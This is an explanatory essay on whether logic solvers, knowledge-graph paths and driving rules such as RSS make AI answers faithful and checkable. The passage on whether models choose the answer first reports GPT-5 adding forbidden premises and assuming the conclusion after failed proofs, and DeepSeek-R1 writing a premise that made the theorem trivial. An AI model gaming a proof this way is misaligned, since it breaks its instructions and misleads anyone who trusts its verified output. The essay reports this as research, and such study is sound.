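Some formulas don't parse, for instance because a bracket is missing. The solver rejects these, and the system can send the solver's error message back to the language model for another attempt. This works well. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote formulas and proofs in Lean for 303 logic problems, with up to three revisions. When the models wrote both together, 87–99% of the results compiled.

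A formula that parses but has the wrong meaning causes no error message. The table gives four examples.

| Error | What the text says | What the formulas say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed conditional | Only people with a badge may enter. | Everyone with a badge may enter. | The solver proves that Ana may enter. |
| Wrong quantifier scope | If anyone forces the door, the alarm sounds. | If everyone forces the door, the alarm sounds. | One burglar isn't enough to prove that the alarm sounds. |
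| Missing background fact | Ben handed in his badge for good. | Nothing connects handing in a badge with no longer having one. | The solver can't prove that Ben may not enter. |
| One relation with two names | Ben has no badge. | The rule uses "hasBadge", but the fact about Ben uses "carriesBadge". | The solver can't prove that Ben may not enter. |

Some of these errors are more dangerous than others. In standard logic, leaving out a fact can only remove conclusions. Giving one relation two names can't add any either, because a proof that works with two names also works with one. These two errors make the solver return "can't be determined" too often, but they don't make it prove anything false. Reversing a conditional, dropping one of a rule's conditions, or inventing a premise can make it prove something false. If the formulas contradict one another, the solver can prove anything.

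Legal texts often omit background facts because their writers assume readers know them. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared language models with a solver on legal reasoning. The solver classified a substantial share of cases as neutral for lack of information, while the language models reached a conclusion more often, even when they reasoned from formulas. The models may have filled in facts that a lawyer would also assume, but readers cannot check those facts because they do not appear in the formulas.

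Some sentences have no single correct translation. "A guard checks every badge" could mean that one guard checks them all or that each badge gets checked by some guard. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a linguistic representation that leaves such choices open so that the system doesn't settle on one reading too early.

### How accurate are the translations?

Researchers have often measured translation into logic with FOLIO, a dataset of 487 short stories written by experts. Each sentence comes with a logical formula, and each story has conclusions labelled true, false or unknown. FOLIO's developers counted a translation as correct if it led a logic solver to the right label. By this measure, GPT-4 scored about 52% without worked examples and 62% with them.

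The measure can understate or overstate how well a model translates. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* that a story with one mistranslated sentence can get the same score as one in which every sentence is mistranslated. Wrong formulas can also lead to the right label. For example, if the question were whether Cleo may enter, and the text didn't mention Cleo, the correct and the reversed badge rule would both give "unknown".

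Brunello and colleagues therefore compared formulas directly. They gave each model a sentence and a list of relations with their meanings, so that it only had to write the formula. A solver then checked whether the formula was logically equivalent to a reference by looking for a situation in which one was true and the other false. For the two badge rules, it would easily find a situation in which somebody has a badge but may not enter.

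OpenAI's o3-mini correctly translated 94% of 159 sentences from logic exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from the FOLIO dataset. Three other models scored 84–85% on the exercises and 72–74% on FOLIO. Brunello and colleagues inspected 302 FOLIO sentences that two of the models had failed every time, and found that the dataset's reference formula was wrong in 93. Without those 93, o3-mini's FOLIO score would be about 85%.

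Even at 94% accuracy, a proof that depends on five sentences has only about a 73% chance (0.94⁵) of having all five translated correctly, if the errors are independent. The test was also easier than most real uses, because the models didn't have to choose the relations themselves. A model that has to choose them can give the same relation two names.

Newer models would probably score higher on the same sentences. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 without supplying any relations, though they scored the models' answers instead of comparing formulas with a reference. When the models were free to choose an answer, they got 85–87% of the FOLIO problems right and 70–72% of those in Multi-LogiEval, a second dataset. They often answered "uncertain" (27–43% of cases), but when they answered that a conclusion was proved or disproved, they were right 94–98% of the time.

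Kim and colleagues also examined 124 proofs that led to wrong answers, including some from runs in which they had told the model what to prove. A language model acting as judge rated the formulas accurate in 95 of them. A valid proof from accurate formulas can't lead to a wrong answer if the premises are consistent, so either the dataset's labels or premises were faulty in those cases, or the judge missed a mistranslation. Kim and colleagues found examples of both.

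### Checking a formula against a sentence

Developers rarely have a reference formula for a new text, so they need other ways to find mistranslations, such as translating the model's formula back into words. If the reversed badge rule comes back as "Everyone with a badge may enter", a person who compares it with the original should notice the difference.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automated this with a third translation. A language model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model tries to work out which step went wrong and repairs it, for up to three rounds.

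They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both since succeeded by newer models. The two formulas agreed for 45–67% of the rules before any repair, depending on the model and the type of law, and for 79–86% after repair. Twenty-six rules had at least one setting in which every repair method failed. Typical problems were exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depend on another quantity, and concepts missing from the fixed vocabulary.

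The two formulas can agree even when the translation is wrong. Suppose the model reverses the badge rule, then accurately translates the reversed formula into "Everyone with a badge may enter" and accurately formalizes that sentence. The two formulas are identical, so the check passes. It can catch the reversal only if one of the later steps fails to preserve it. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses errors that affect both formulas in the same way. They used a separate model to compare the original rules with the back-translations. Across all their methods, it found a serious difference in 16% of the rules that had passed and 29% of those that had failed. These figures are rough because that model is unreliable on legal language.

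Another check is to translate the same sentence several times and see whether the results agree. LINC takes several translations from one model and accepts the majority answer. Comparing the formulas themselves is stricter, because different formulas can lead to the same answer.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks find wrong formulas that run and give the expected verdict. Its test set has 950 formalizations of 197 problems, and 260 of the formalizations are not equivalent to the reference. That proportion describes the test set, not the error rate of a particular model. The score below is the chance that a check rates a randomly chosen correct formalization above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

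| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| The solver's verdict | 0.500 |
| Back-translation (on a different set of 488) | 0.578 |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.863 |
| A language model trained to find wrong formalizations | 0.961 |

In this test, every wrong formalization is chosen to produce the same solver verdict as a correct one, so the verdict scores 0.5. Back-translation scores barely higher, which would be expected if most wrong formulas stay the same when translated into words and back. Repeated attempts at formalization can produce the same mistake.

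The trained model learned from thousands of formalizations that a solver had compared with a reference. In use, it receives only the problem and the new formalization, and estimates the probability that they match. It seems to be the most useful of these checks, but it is a neural network with 27 billion parameters. Developers who rely on it use one opaque model to check another's work, although Singh and colleagues could partly locate errors from the checking model's internal states.

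### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a system of this kind to companies whose chatbots answer questions about rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A customer uploads a document, such as a refund policy, and language models translate it into formal rules. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

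One of their examples shows what the solver adds. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 fee. Visitors can pay up to half the admission with credits, which are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and the chatbot says no.

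The chatbot seems to be right only if she doesn't use credits, in which case she would pay (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. With credits, admission is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.13. She can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the other $23.13 in cash, which comes to $35.34 with tax. Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer, but the solver found a combination that refutes it and that anyone can check by arithmetic.

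#### What the system checks, and who approves the rules

The solver compares the translated answer with the translated rules, not with the original document. The comparison omits anything that has no variable in the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if no variable records whether a note is fake. The system lists parts of a text that it couldn't translate, and the customer's software determines what to do with the result.

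AWS tells customers to review the rules before using them. Customers can read each rule in formal notation or in English generated from fixed templates, so no language model can misdescribe it. Since February 2026, they can also see the passages each rule came from, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026).

Customers can test the rules too. The solver generates a scenario from the rules, and the customer says whether it could happen. Testing could reveal the reversed badge rule. If a manager submits "Ana has a badge but may not enter" as a possible scenario, the system will report that it contradicts the rules. But tests find only the errors that the tested scenarios expose, and careful reading gets harder as documents grow. The system produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning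 checks concepts* warns customers to remove near-duplicates such as "tenureMonths" and "monthsOfService", which can confuse the translation.

An and colleagues report a case that shows why review matters. An airline's policy first states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The system turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. If a flight left without a passenger who had been denied boarding, this rule contradicted another that granted the passenger a refund. After several hours of human revision, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from 2. These results come from a single policy, and only about a third of the tests were kept out of the revision.

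#### What "99%" covers

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't define the accuracy in its title. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". A reader could take this to mean that the system recognises 99% of correct answers.

The research paper reports a figure above 99% for a different measure, which An and colleagues call soundness. It is the share of all decisions that did not approve an incorrect answer. They tested 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the formal rules.

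| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which uses no solver | 976 | 118 | 93.0% |

Amazon's system recognised only 14.9% of the correct answers, and 42.4% of its decisions were right. A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. Of the 179 approvals, 10 (5.6%) were mistaken, which is the relevant figure for someone who sees an approval.

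An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards caution, and they report the other figures beside it. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want few wrong approvals. A rejected answer can go to a human agent or back to the chatbot with the solver's counterexample. Three rounds of such feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses, though only the system itself judged the revised answers.

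In the same experiment, the system approved 27 incorrect answers and 317 correct ones when it used a single translation. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the wrong approvals, but also 148 of the right ones. The remaining 10 wrong approvals must have come either from models agreeing on a wrong translation or from errors in the rules themselves.

### Does the model choose the answer first?

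A language model might reach an answer first and then write formulas that lead to it. The solver's proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't show why the model wrote those formulas. Kim and colleagues looked for signs of this.

Researchers told the models which answer to prove, and ran each problem once with "true" and once with "false". Accurate formulas from consistent premises can't support both. In some runs, the researchers added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Even so, each model proved both answers for only 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, and for at most 4 once problems with dataset errors were removed. Models that couldn't prove the requested answer usually reported failure. The hint may have had some effect, since the judge found inaccurate formulas in 17 of 49 wrong proofs with it and 12 of 75 without it.

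The results were worse when the models had to write the formulas first and prove the conclusion in a separate step. Over 909 runs, GPT-5 added premises in the second step 107 times, although its instructions forbade this. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it assumed the conclusion. It tended to do so after earlier proof attempts had failed, which suggests this was more a last resort than a plan. Developers can catch this by comparing the premises before and after the proof.

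DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed its premises, but some of its formulas were wrong from the start. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Connecting the two requires a background rule that links winning in a city with winning at the games held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it were about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

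This single case is the study's closest example of formulas written to fit an answer, and the judge did not detect it. GPT-5 translated the same premise accurately, couldn't complete the proof without assuming the conclusion, and answered "uncertain". The dataset's label is "true", so DeepSeek-R1's answer counted as correct and GPT-5's as wrong.

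## Does a knowledge-graph path show why a system answered?

A knowledge graph supplies premises as stored facts that people can look up, whereas a language model that translates a text into logic writes the premises itself. Some systems therefore explain an answer with a path, a chain of stored facts that leads from the user or the question to the answer.

*Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (Xian, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from online shopping. A customer had bought an iPhone and viewed a charging cable. Other customers who bought a certain phone case also bought that cable, so the system recommended the case. For question answering, *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Who is the child of Alice?" The graph records that Alice is married to Bob and that Bob is the father of Charlie, so the path runs from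 Alice through Bob to Charlie.

A path is true if all its facts are true, plausible if users find it convincing, and faithful if it shows what produced the answer. A path can have any one of these properties without the others. Even a true path may not justify the answer. If Alice is married to Bob and Bob is Charlie's father, Charlie still isn't Alice's child if he is from Bob's earlier marriage.

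### Paths that lead to the recommendation

The shopping system, PGPR, learns to walk through the graph from a customer to products in at most three steps. It tries many routes, and the products where they end become candidates. Xian and colleagues say the resulting explanations "directly reflect how the decisions are generated".

This is true of how the system found the phone case, since it can't recommend a product that no path reaches. But the path doesn't determine the product's rank. In tests on phones and accessories, the search found an average of 117 valid paths per customer, which led to 58 different products. The system recommended the ten with the highest scores, using this formula:

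score = (u + p) · i + b

u and i are learned vectors (lists of numbers) for the customer and the product, p is a vector for the relation "purchase", and b is a number specific to the product. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The formula does not use the path. The path can explain why the case was among the 58 candidates, but the vectors determine whether it is among the ten the customer sees.

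The vectors also steer the search. Products in this dataset have an average of more than 1,700 links to words from reviews, and the system uses a vector score to choose at most 250 links to keep at each step. The reward used to train the search comes from the same formula that later ranks the products. According to *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024), people also have to specify in advance which path patterns can receive a reward. If several paths lead to the same product, the customer sees the one with the highest probability under the trained search. The explanation doesn't include why that path was more probable than the others.

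Xian and colleagues also report that recommending products directly from vectors, without a path, works slightly better than PGPR, so the reason to use paths is to explain recommendations rather than to make them more accurate.

### Paths attached afterwards

Xian and colleagues contrast PGPR with a 2018 recommender by Qingyao Ai and colleagues, which chooses products by comparing vectors and then looks for a path between the customer and each chosen product. Switching off the path search wouldn't change any recommendation. The graph's facts do influence the recommendations by shaping the vectors during training, but each vector combines the influence of many facts, so a path of three facts can't show how much any of them contributed.

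Other systems combine many paths into one vector and present the path with the largest learned weight, called "attention", as the explanation. That path entered the computation, but its weight alone doesn't show that the answer would have been different without the path, or that the system used the path's relations as a person would.

### Paths that a language model writes or retrieves

In *Reasoning on Graphs*, a language model generates a sequence of relations, such as "married to" followed by "father of". A program retrieves the paths in the graph that match this sequence, and the model receives these paths as input and generates an answer. The paths show which facts the model received, but not which of them it used, or whether it could have produced the same answer from its training alone.

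In *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a small language model writes the path itself, while a program blocks any step that isn't in the graph. Once the path is complete, the model proposes an answer without that restriction. The system collects ten paths with their proposed answers, and a larger model reads them to give the final answer. On one set of complex questions, leaving out the larger model lowered the overall score from 60.9 to 39.4 out of 100. Much of the system's performance therefore comes from how the larger model chooses among the paths, and there is no record of how it does this.

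Both systems learn from the shortest paths between the entities in a question and its known answer, but a short connection isn't always a good reason for the answer. One of the paper's examples of successful reasoning identifies the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson. The path leads from Ferguson to one of his children, then to the child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but two people can have a child without being married.

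Many correct answers could also come from the model's memory. ChatGPT alone correctly answered 59.3% of the questions in a simpler set, compared with 92.6% for the full system. *MemoReason* (2026) tested memory's influence by replacing the entities in documents with fictitious ones. Every model did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement. The test used documents rather than graphs, but a model reading a path could rely on its memory in the same way.

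Some systems compress the retrieved part of the graph into vectors and insert these into the language model's input, instead of giving it readable facts. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) points out that nobody can then determine exactly which entities influenced the input. It replaces the compressing network with one whose output is a sum of separate contributions from each entity. On biomedical questions, the entities with the largest contributions were usually poorly connected to one another, so a path through the graph would have misrepresented which entities mattered. The method makes the compression step traceable, but it doesn't show how the language model uses the result.

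### Invented paths and constrained decoding

A language model that generates paths without restrictions can produce made-up facts. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023) tested PLM, an earlier recommender that generates a path one entity or relation at a time. The test counted how many of PLM's paths existed in the graph up to each step.

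| Path exists up to | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 58% | 65% |
| Step 2 | 35% | 24% |
| Step 3 | 6% | 10% |

Their own system, PEARLM, prevents this with constrained decoding. Before the model chooses the next item in the path, a program looks up which items can follow in the graph and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the path has reached Johnny Depp and the relation "starred in", the model can continue with one of his films but not with *Interstellar*. When the same method is applied to PLM, all of its paths exist in the graph too.

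The constraint hardly affected the quality of the recommendations. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, PLM scored 0.27 on films and 0.28 on music both with and without it. PEARLM's scores fell by 0.01 on each. Developers can therefore have real paths with almost no loss of quality. But this also suggests that the recommendations didn't depend much on whether the paths were real, since PLM's were about as good when more than 90% of its explanations contained an invented fact.

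Graph-constrained reasoning gave a similar result on complex questions. Without the constraint, accuracy was almost the same, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph. In one case, the model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he was from Mobile, Alabama, which it can't have derived from "Tampa". With the constraint, the path and the answer both ended at Mobile. That path is true, but the model may still have got the answer from whatever source it used without the constraint.

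Luo and colleagues nevertheless call every path that exists in the graph "faithful", as do Balloccu and colleagues. Research on retrieval often uses the word differently. For example, *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) defines faithfulness as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. A system could score 100% on either measure by answering from memory and finding suitable evidence afterwards.

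Users can find an invented path convincing. Balloccu and colleagues showed 164 people film recommendations with several kinds of explanation. Among participants who weren't warned about errors, explanations with false paths scored 2.00 for transparency on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.66 for the ordinary "because you watched" explanation and 2.29 for true paths. Trust was lower for false paths (1.51) than for ordinary explanations (1.67), so the false paths didn't fully convince participants. But only 23.3% of all participants identified the inaccuracies.

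### Does the answer change when the graph changes?

The most direct test of faithfulness is to remove or alter a fact on the path and run the system again, as Mättas and colleagues recommend for any system that cites stored facts. If the answer stays the same, the system may not have used the fact, or it may have found another route. PGPR had about two paths to each phone product, so it could still recommend the case after losing one of them. If the answer changes, the cause may be general damage to the graph, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing other facts at random.

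#### The altered-graph experiment

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, altered entire graphs. They trained two question-answering models, RN and MHGRN, and two recommenders, KGCN and RippleNet, with the original graphs. They then froze the models, altered every fact in the graphs, and tested the models again. They made five kinds of change:

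- **Swapped:** random pairs of facts exchange their relations.
- **Replaced:** each fact gets the relation that seems least likely for its two entities.
- **Rewired:** each fact keeps its first entity and relation but leads to a different entity, one not linked to the first.
- **Deleted:** only ten facts remain.
- **Learned:** a program learns which relations to replace so that the facts become implausible while the model keeps performing well.

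For the question sets CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the table shows the percentage of correct answers. For music (Last.FM) and films (MovieLens), it shows the percentage of comparisons in which the recommender ranks an item the user chose higher than one they didn't choose, so random ranking would score 50.

| Task and model | No graph | Original | Swapped | Replaced | Rewired | Deleted | Learned |
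|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, RN | 53.4 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 55.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| OpenBookQA, RN | 62.0 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 67.3 |
| OpenBookQA, MHGRN | 62.0 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Music, KGCN | 50.8 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 |
| Music, RippleNet | 50.8 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 46.0 | 56.3 |
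| Films, KGCN | 91.3 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 96.5 |
| Films, RippleNet | 91.3 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 97.3 |

Raman and colleagues used three measures of how much the graphs had changed. To compare meaning, they had a model trained on the original graph estimate how likely each fact in the altered graph was, then averaged the estimates. The original graphs scored 0.93 to 0.97, and the graphs with learned changes scored 0.25 to 0.40. The other two measures compare how many links each entity has and how closely its neighbours are linked to one another. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. After the learned changes, the link score was below 0.002 for every task. The neighbour score was about 0.09 for the question sets, and the researchers didn't use it for the recommenders.

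The meaning score covers only the facts that remain, so a graph with ten facts left still scores above 0.9. The structural measures treat each relation separately, so they fall when a relation changes even if the same entities remain connected. Because the learned changes alter only relations, they show at most that the models didn't need the right relations. The models may still have needed the right entities to be connected.

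This is still a serious problem for path explanations. On OpenBookQA and both recommendation tasks, swapping or replacing the relations lowered scores by at most 0.7 points. An explanation such as "print is the antonym of handwritten" suggests that the system used "antonym" to reach its answer. If the model does just as well with "print does not desire handwritten", it probably didn't rely on that relation.

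On OpenBookQA, MHGRN scored 67.6% with nearly all facts deleted from its graph, compared with 62.0% for a model that never had a graph. It still scored 66.4% when the researchers replaced everything it computed from the graph with zeros. Most of the graph's benefit may therefore come from its effect on training rather than from facts the model uses to answer each question.

The results on CommonsenseQA are less damaging. All four simple changes removed the graph's benefit, so the models depended on its content. The learned changes preserved just over half of the benefit, but the program had searched for changes that would keep performance high. This shows that misleading graphs can work well, but it doesn't show that most damage is harmless. RippleNet also did worse when the researchers rewired its graph. The music results are weak evidence because the best scores are only about six points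 above chance.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the highest-weighted paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graphs averaged about 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 to 0.11 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed only slightly, but their low scores suggest that the explanations were often implausible even before anyone altered the graph.

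#### Audits of graph retrieval with language models

These models are much older and smaller than the language models that now search knowledge graphs. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested GraphRAG systems, in which a language model receives facts and passages from a graph. Three of the systems were agents that explore the graph step by step and then cite the entities that support their answers. One of these agents had to submit its evidence before its answer, and another could cite only entities it had visited. The researchers excluded questions that the language model could answer without the graph, which left 25. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

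| System | Full graph | Cited entities removed | As many others removed at random | Only cited entities left | Visited but uncited entities removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 76 | 36 | 84 | 68 | 68 |
| Agent, evidence first | 80 | 32 | 76 | 28 | 68 |
| Agent, visited entities only | 72 | 40 | 80 | 24 | 60 |
| No agent | 60 | 28 | 59 | 48 | 56 |

Removing the cited entities changed 68–80% of the answers, while random removals changed 31–53%, so the answers often depended on the cited entities. But the citations were incomplete, since the agents visited ten to twelve entities for each question and cited about two. Requiring one agent to give its evidence first didn't make that evidence sufficient, as its accuracy fell from 80% to 28% when it could use only what it had cited.

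With only 25 questions, each is worth four percentage points. The large drop after removing cited entities is convincing, but the last column differs from the full graph by only one to three questions, so the evidence that uncited entities influenced the answers is weaker.

Reporting everything the system retrieved would not solve the problem, because the useful evidence would be hard to find among the other passages. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) found that about five in six of the passages GraphRAG retrieved were not among the correct ones. The citations in GraphRAG's answers were much more selective, and at least as good as those of the systems it was compared with. But citations alone can omit context that affected the answer.

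### Errors that enter before the path

A path can be real and faithful but answer the wrong question. If someone asks who founded Apple and the system links "Apple" to Apple Records, the path leads to the Beatles, who did found that company. Removing that fact would change the answer, so the path would pass the test for faithfulness. A user could notice the mistake if the explanation gave the record label's full name, but not if it showed only "Apple".

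Experiments often leave out this step. Like earlier researchers, Luo and colleagues assume that the entities in each question are already correctly linked to the graph. Their results therefore don't measure how often a system would start from the wrong entity.

Translating a question into a formal query carries the same risks as translating words into logic. Luo and colleagues say that many generated queries don't run, so they give no answer. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* describes a 2026 system for searching company registers and reports a tool or error rate of 45% for a version limited to structured retrieval, compared with 1.3% for the full system. A query that runs can still have the wrong meaning, for example if it uses "starred in" when someone asked which films an actor directed.

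The graph may also be wrong. Raman and colleagues found mistaken relations in the original graphs, and their alterations happened to correct some of them. Many newer systems use a language model to extract the facts from documents. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) describes a way to check such facts by hand against the cited passages. The checker labels each part of a fact as grounded, over-generalized, distorted or hallucinated. If the passage reads "The drug relieved migraine in some adults," the fact "the drug affects migraine" would be over-generalized, "the drug cures migraine" distorted, and "the drug treats asthma" hallucinated.

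Constrained decoding can't catch any of these mistakes, because it only checks whether a fact is in the graph. Once "the drug cures migraine" is stored there, the constraint allows a path to use it. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that in common GraphRAG systems, failures in extraction, graph structure or retrieval go unnoticed until they cause wrong answers, and proposes measuring each stage separately. A simpler precaution is to store the source passage with each fact, so that a reader can trace a path back to the original text.

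### What a true path is worth

People who use these systems may not care how the model reached an answer, as long as they can check it. If a path leads from JaMarcus Russell to his birthplace, a reader can look up that fact and confirm the answer, even if the model produced the answer from its training and not from the path. The path works like a reference in an encyclopedia article, which supports a statement whether or not the writer learned it from that source.

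*OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites Ahmad and Khan, who found that removing graph retrieval left the wording of answers about as accurate as before but eliminated the evidence that people could trace. The graph was still worth having for that evidence. The paper also cites Sequeda and colleagues, who argue from experience in companies that a knowledge graph provides a formal way to check whether a generated query is valid, as well as access to data that somebody is responsible for.

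This defence works best for factual questions, where a good path can establish the answer. Somebody still has to check the path, and it has to justify the answer, which the path through Ferguson's child does not.

A recommendation has no comparable fact for a path to establish. Large graphs contain so many connections that a path to an unsuitable product may be as easy to find as a path to a good one. In the film graph that Balloccu and colleagues used, an entity has 28 links on average, which allows roughly 22,000 (28³) three-step paths from a typical entity. The existence of one such path to a film therefore gives a user little reason to watch it.

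Customers may also want to know how to change what they see. Someone who no longer wants phone cases might delete the charging cable from their viewing history because the explanation mentioned it. With PGPR, the case could remain in the list if another path led to it, and its rank would stay the same until the developers retrained the vectors. Even a true path connecting the cable to the case could therefore mislead the customer about how to remove the recommendation.

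## Do driving rules explain a car that sees with a neural network?

A reader can look up a doubtful fact in a knowledge graph, but an automated car gets its facts from cameras and other sensors and may have only a second or two to act on them. Engineers have written driving rules far more detailed than the dashcam system's stop rule. Two serious accidents show what such rules can explain when the car has the facts wrong.

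### A formula for a safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. The researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, argued that test driving alone can't establish that a car is safe. Developers would need about 30 billion miles of driving to show that an automated car causes at most one death in a billion hours, a thousandth of the human rate the researchers cite, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. The researchers also wanted people to be able to inspect the model: "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason."

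RSS interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. One of its rules is not to hit someone from behind. For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, w the lead car's speed and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during the response time and must then brake by at least b. B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the lead car.

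Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m while it responds and 55.125 m while it brakes. The lead car needs 25 m to stop, so the required gap is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m. The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Perception gives the lead car's speed as 22 m/s | 35.1 m |
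| The lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 56.5 m |
| The lead car is standing still | 65.4 m |
| Perception misses the lead car | none, because the rule doesn't apply |

Overestimating the lead car's speed by 10% makes the gap about 5 m too short. If the lead car then braked at 8 m/s² and the rear car responded as slowly as the rule permits, the rear car would hit it at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). Until the lead car braked, the trace would show the rear car keeping the distance the rule requires.

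The formula explains a great deal about the car's behaviour. A passenger who wonders why the car keeps so far back can recalculate the gap, and a regulator can object to one of the numbers in the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers because each involves a compromise. If the car assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, it would always keep the 65.4 m gap it needs behind a stationary car, which would prevent normal traffic.

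### What the proof takes for granted

If the gap becomes too short, RSS requires the rear car to brake after its response time until the gap is safe again. If the rear car has stopped, it must not start while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows these rules will never hit the one in front, provided that the lead car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous movement, to confirm the result for motion along a lane. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) builds on RSS and uses its division of situations into safe and dangerous.

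Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first design the driving policy on the assumption that the car has a perfect description of its surroundings. They then consider four kinds of sensing errors: the system may miss an object, report one that isn't there, mismeasure an object's position or speed, or misinterpret an object, for instance by confusing the colours of a traffic light.

Small measurement errors can matter as much as missed objects. In one example, a car travels at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. A 5 m error in the vehicle's position is only about 3% of the distance, but it can determine whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's lane, which requires immediate braking, or at the side of the road.

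They propose building three sensing systems on different technologies and having them vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system has at most a probability p per hour of missing a danger, and at most the same probability of reporting a false one, the probability per hour that the vote is wrong is at most 6cp². The factor c allows for systems that fail together more often than by chance. If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the bound is 0.6 errors per billion hours, which meets the target of one. If c is 2, the bound rises to 1.2 and exceeds the target.

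Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects affect radar but not cameras. The argument is plausible for these cases but less reassuring for an unusual road user whom the software behind several sensors may fail to recognise.

### Rulebooks and shields

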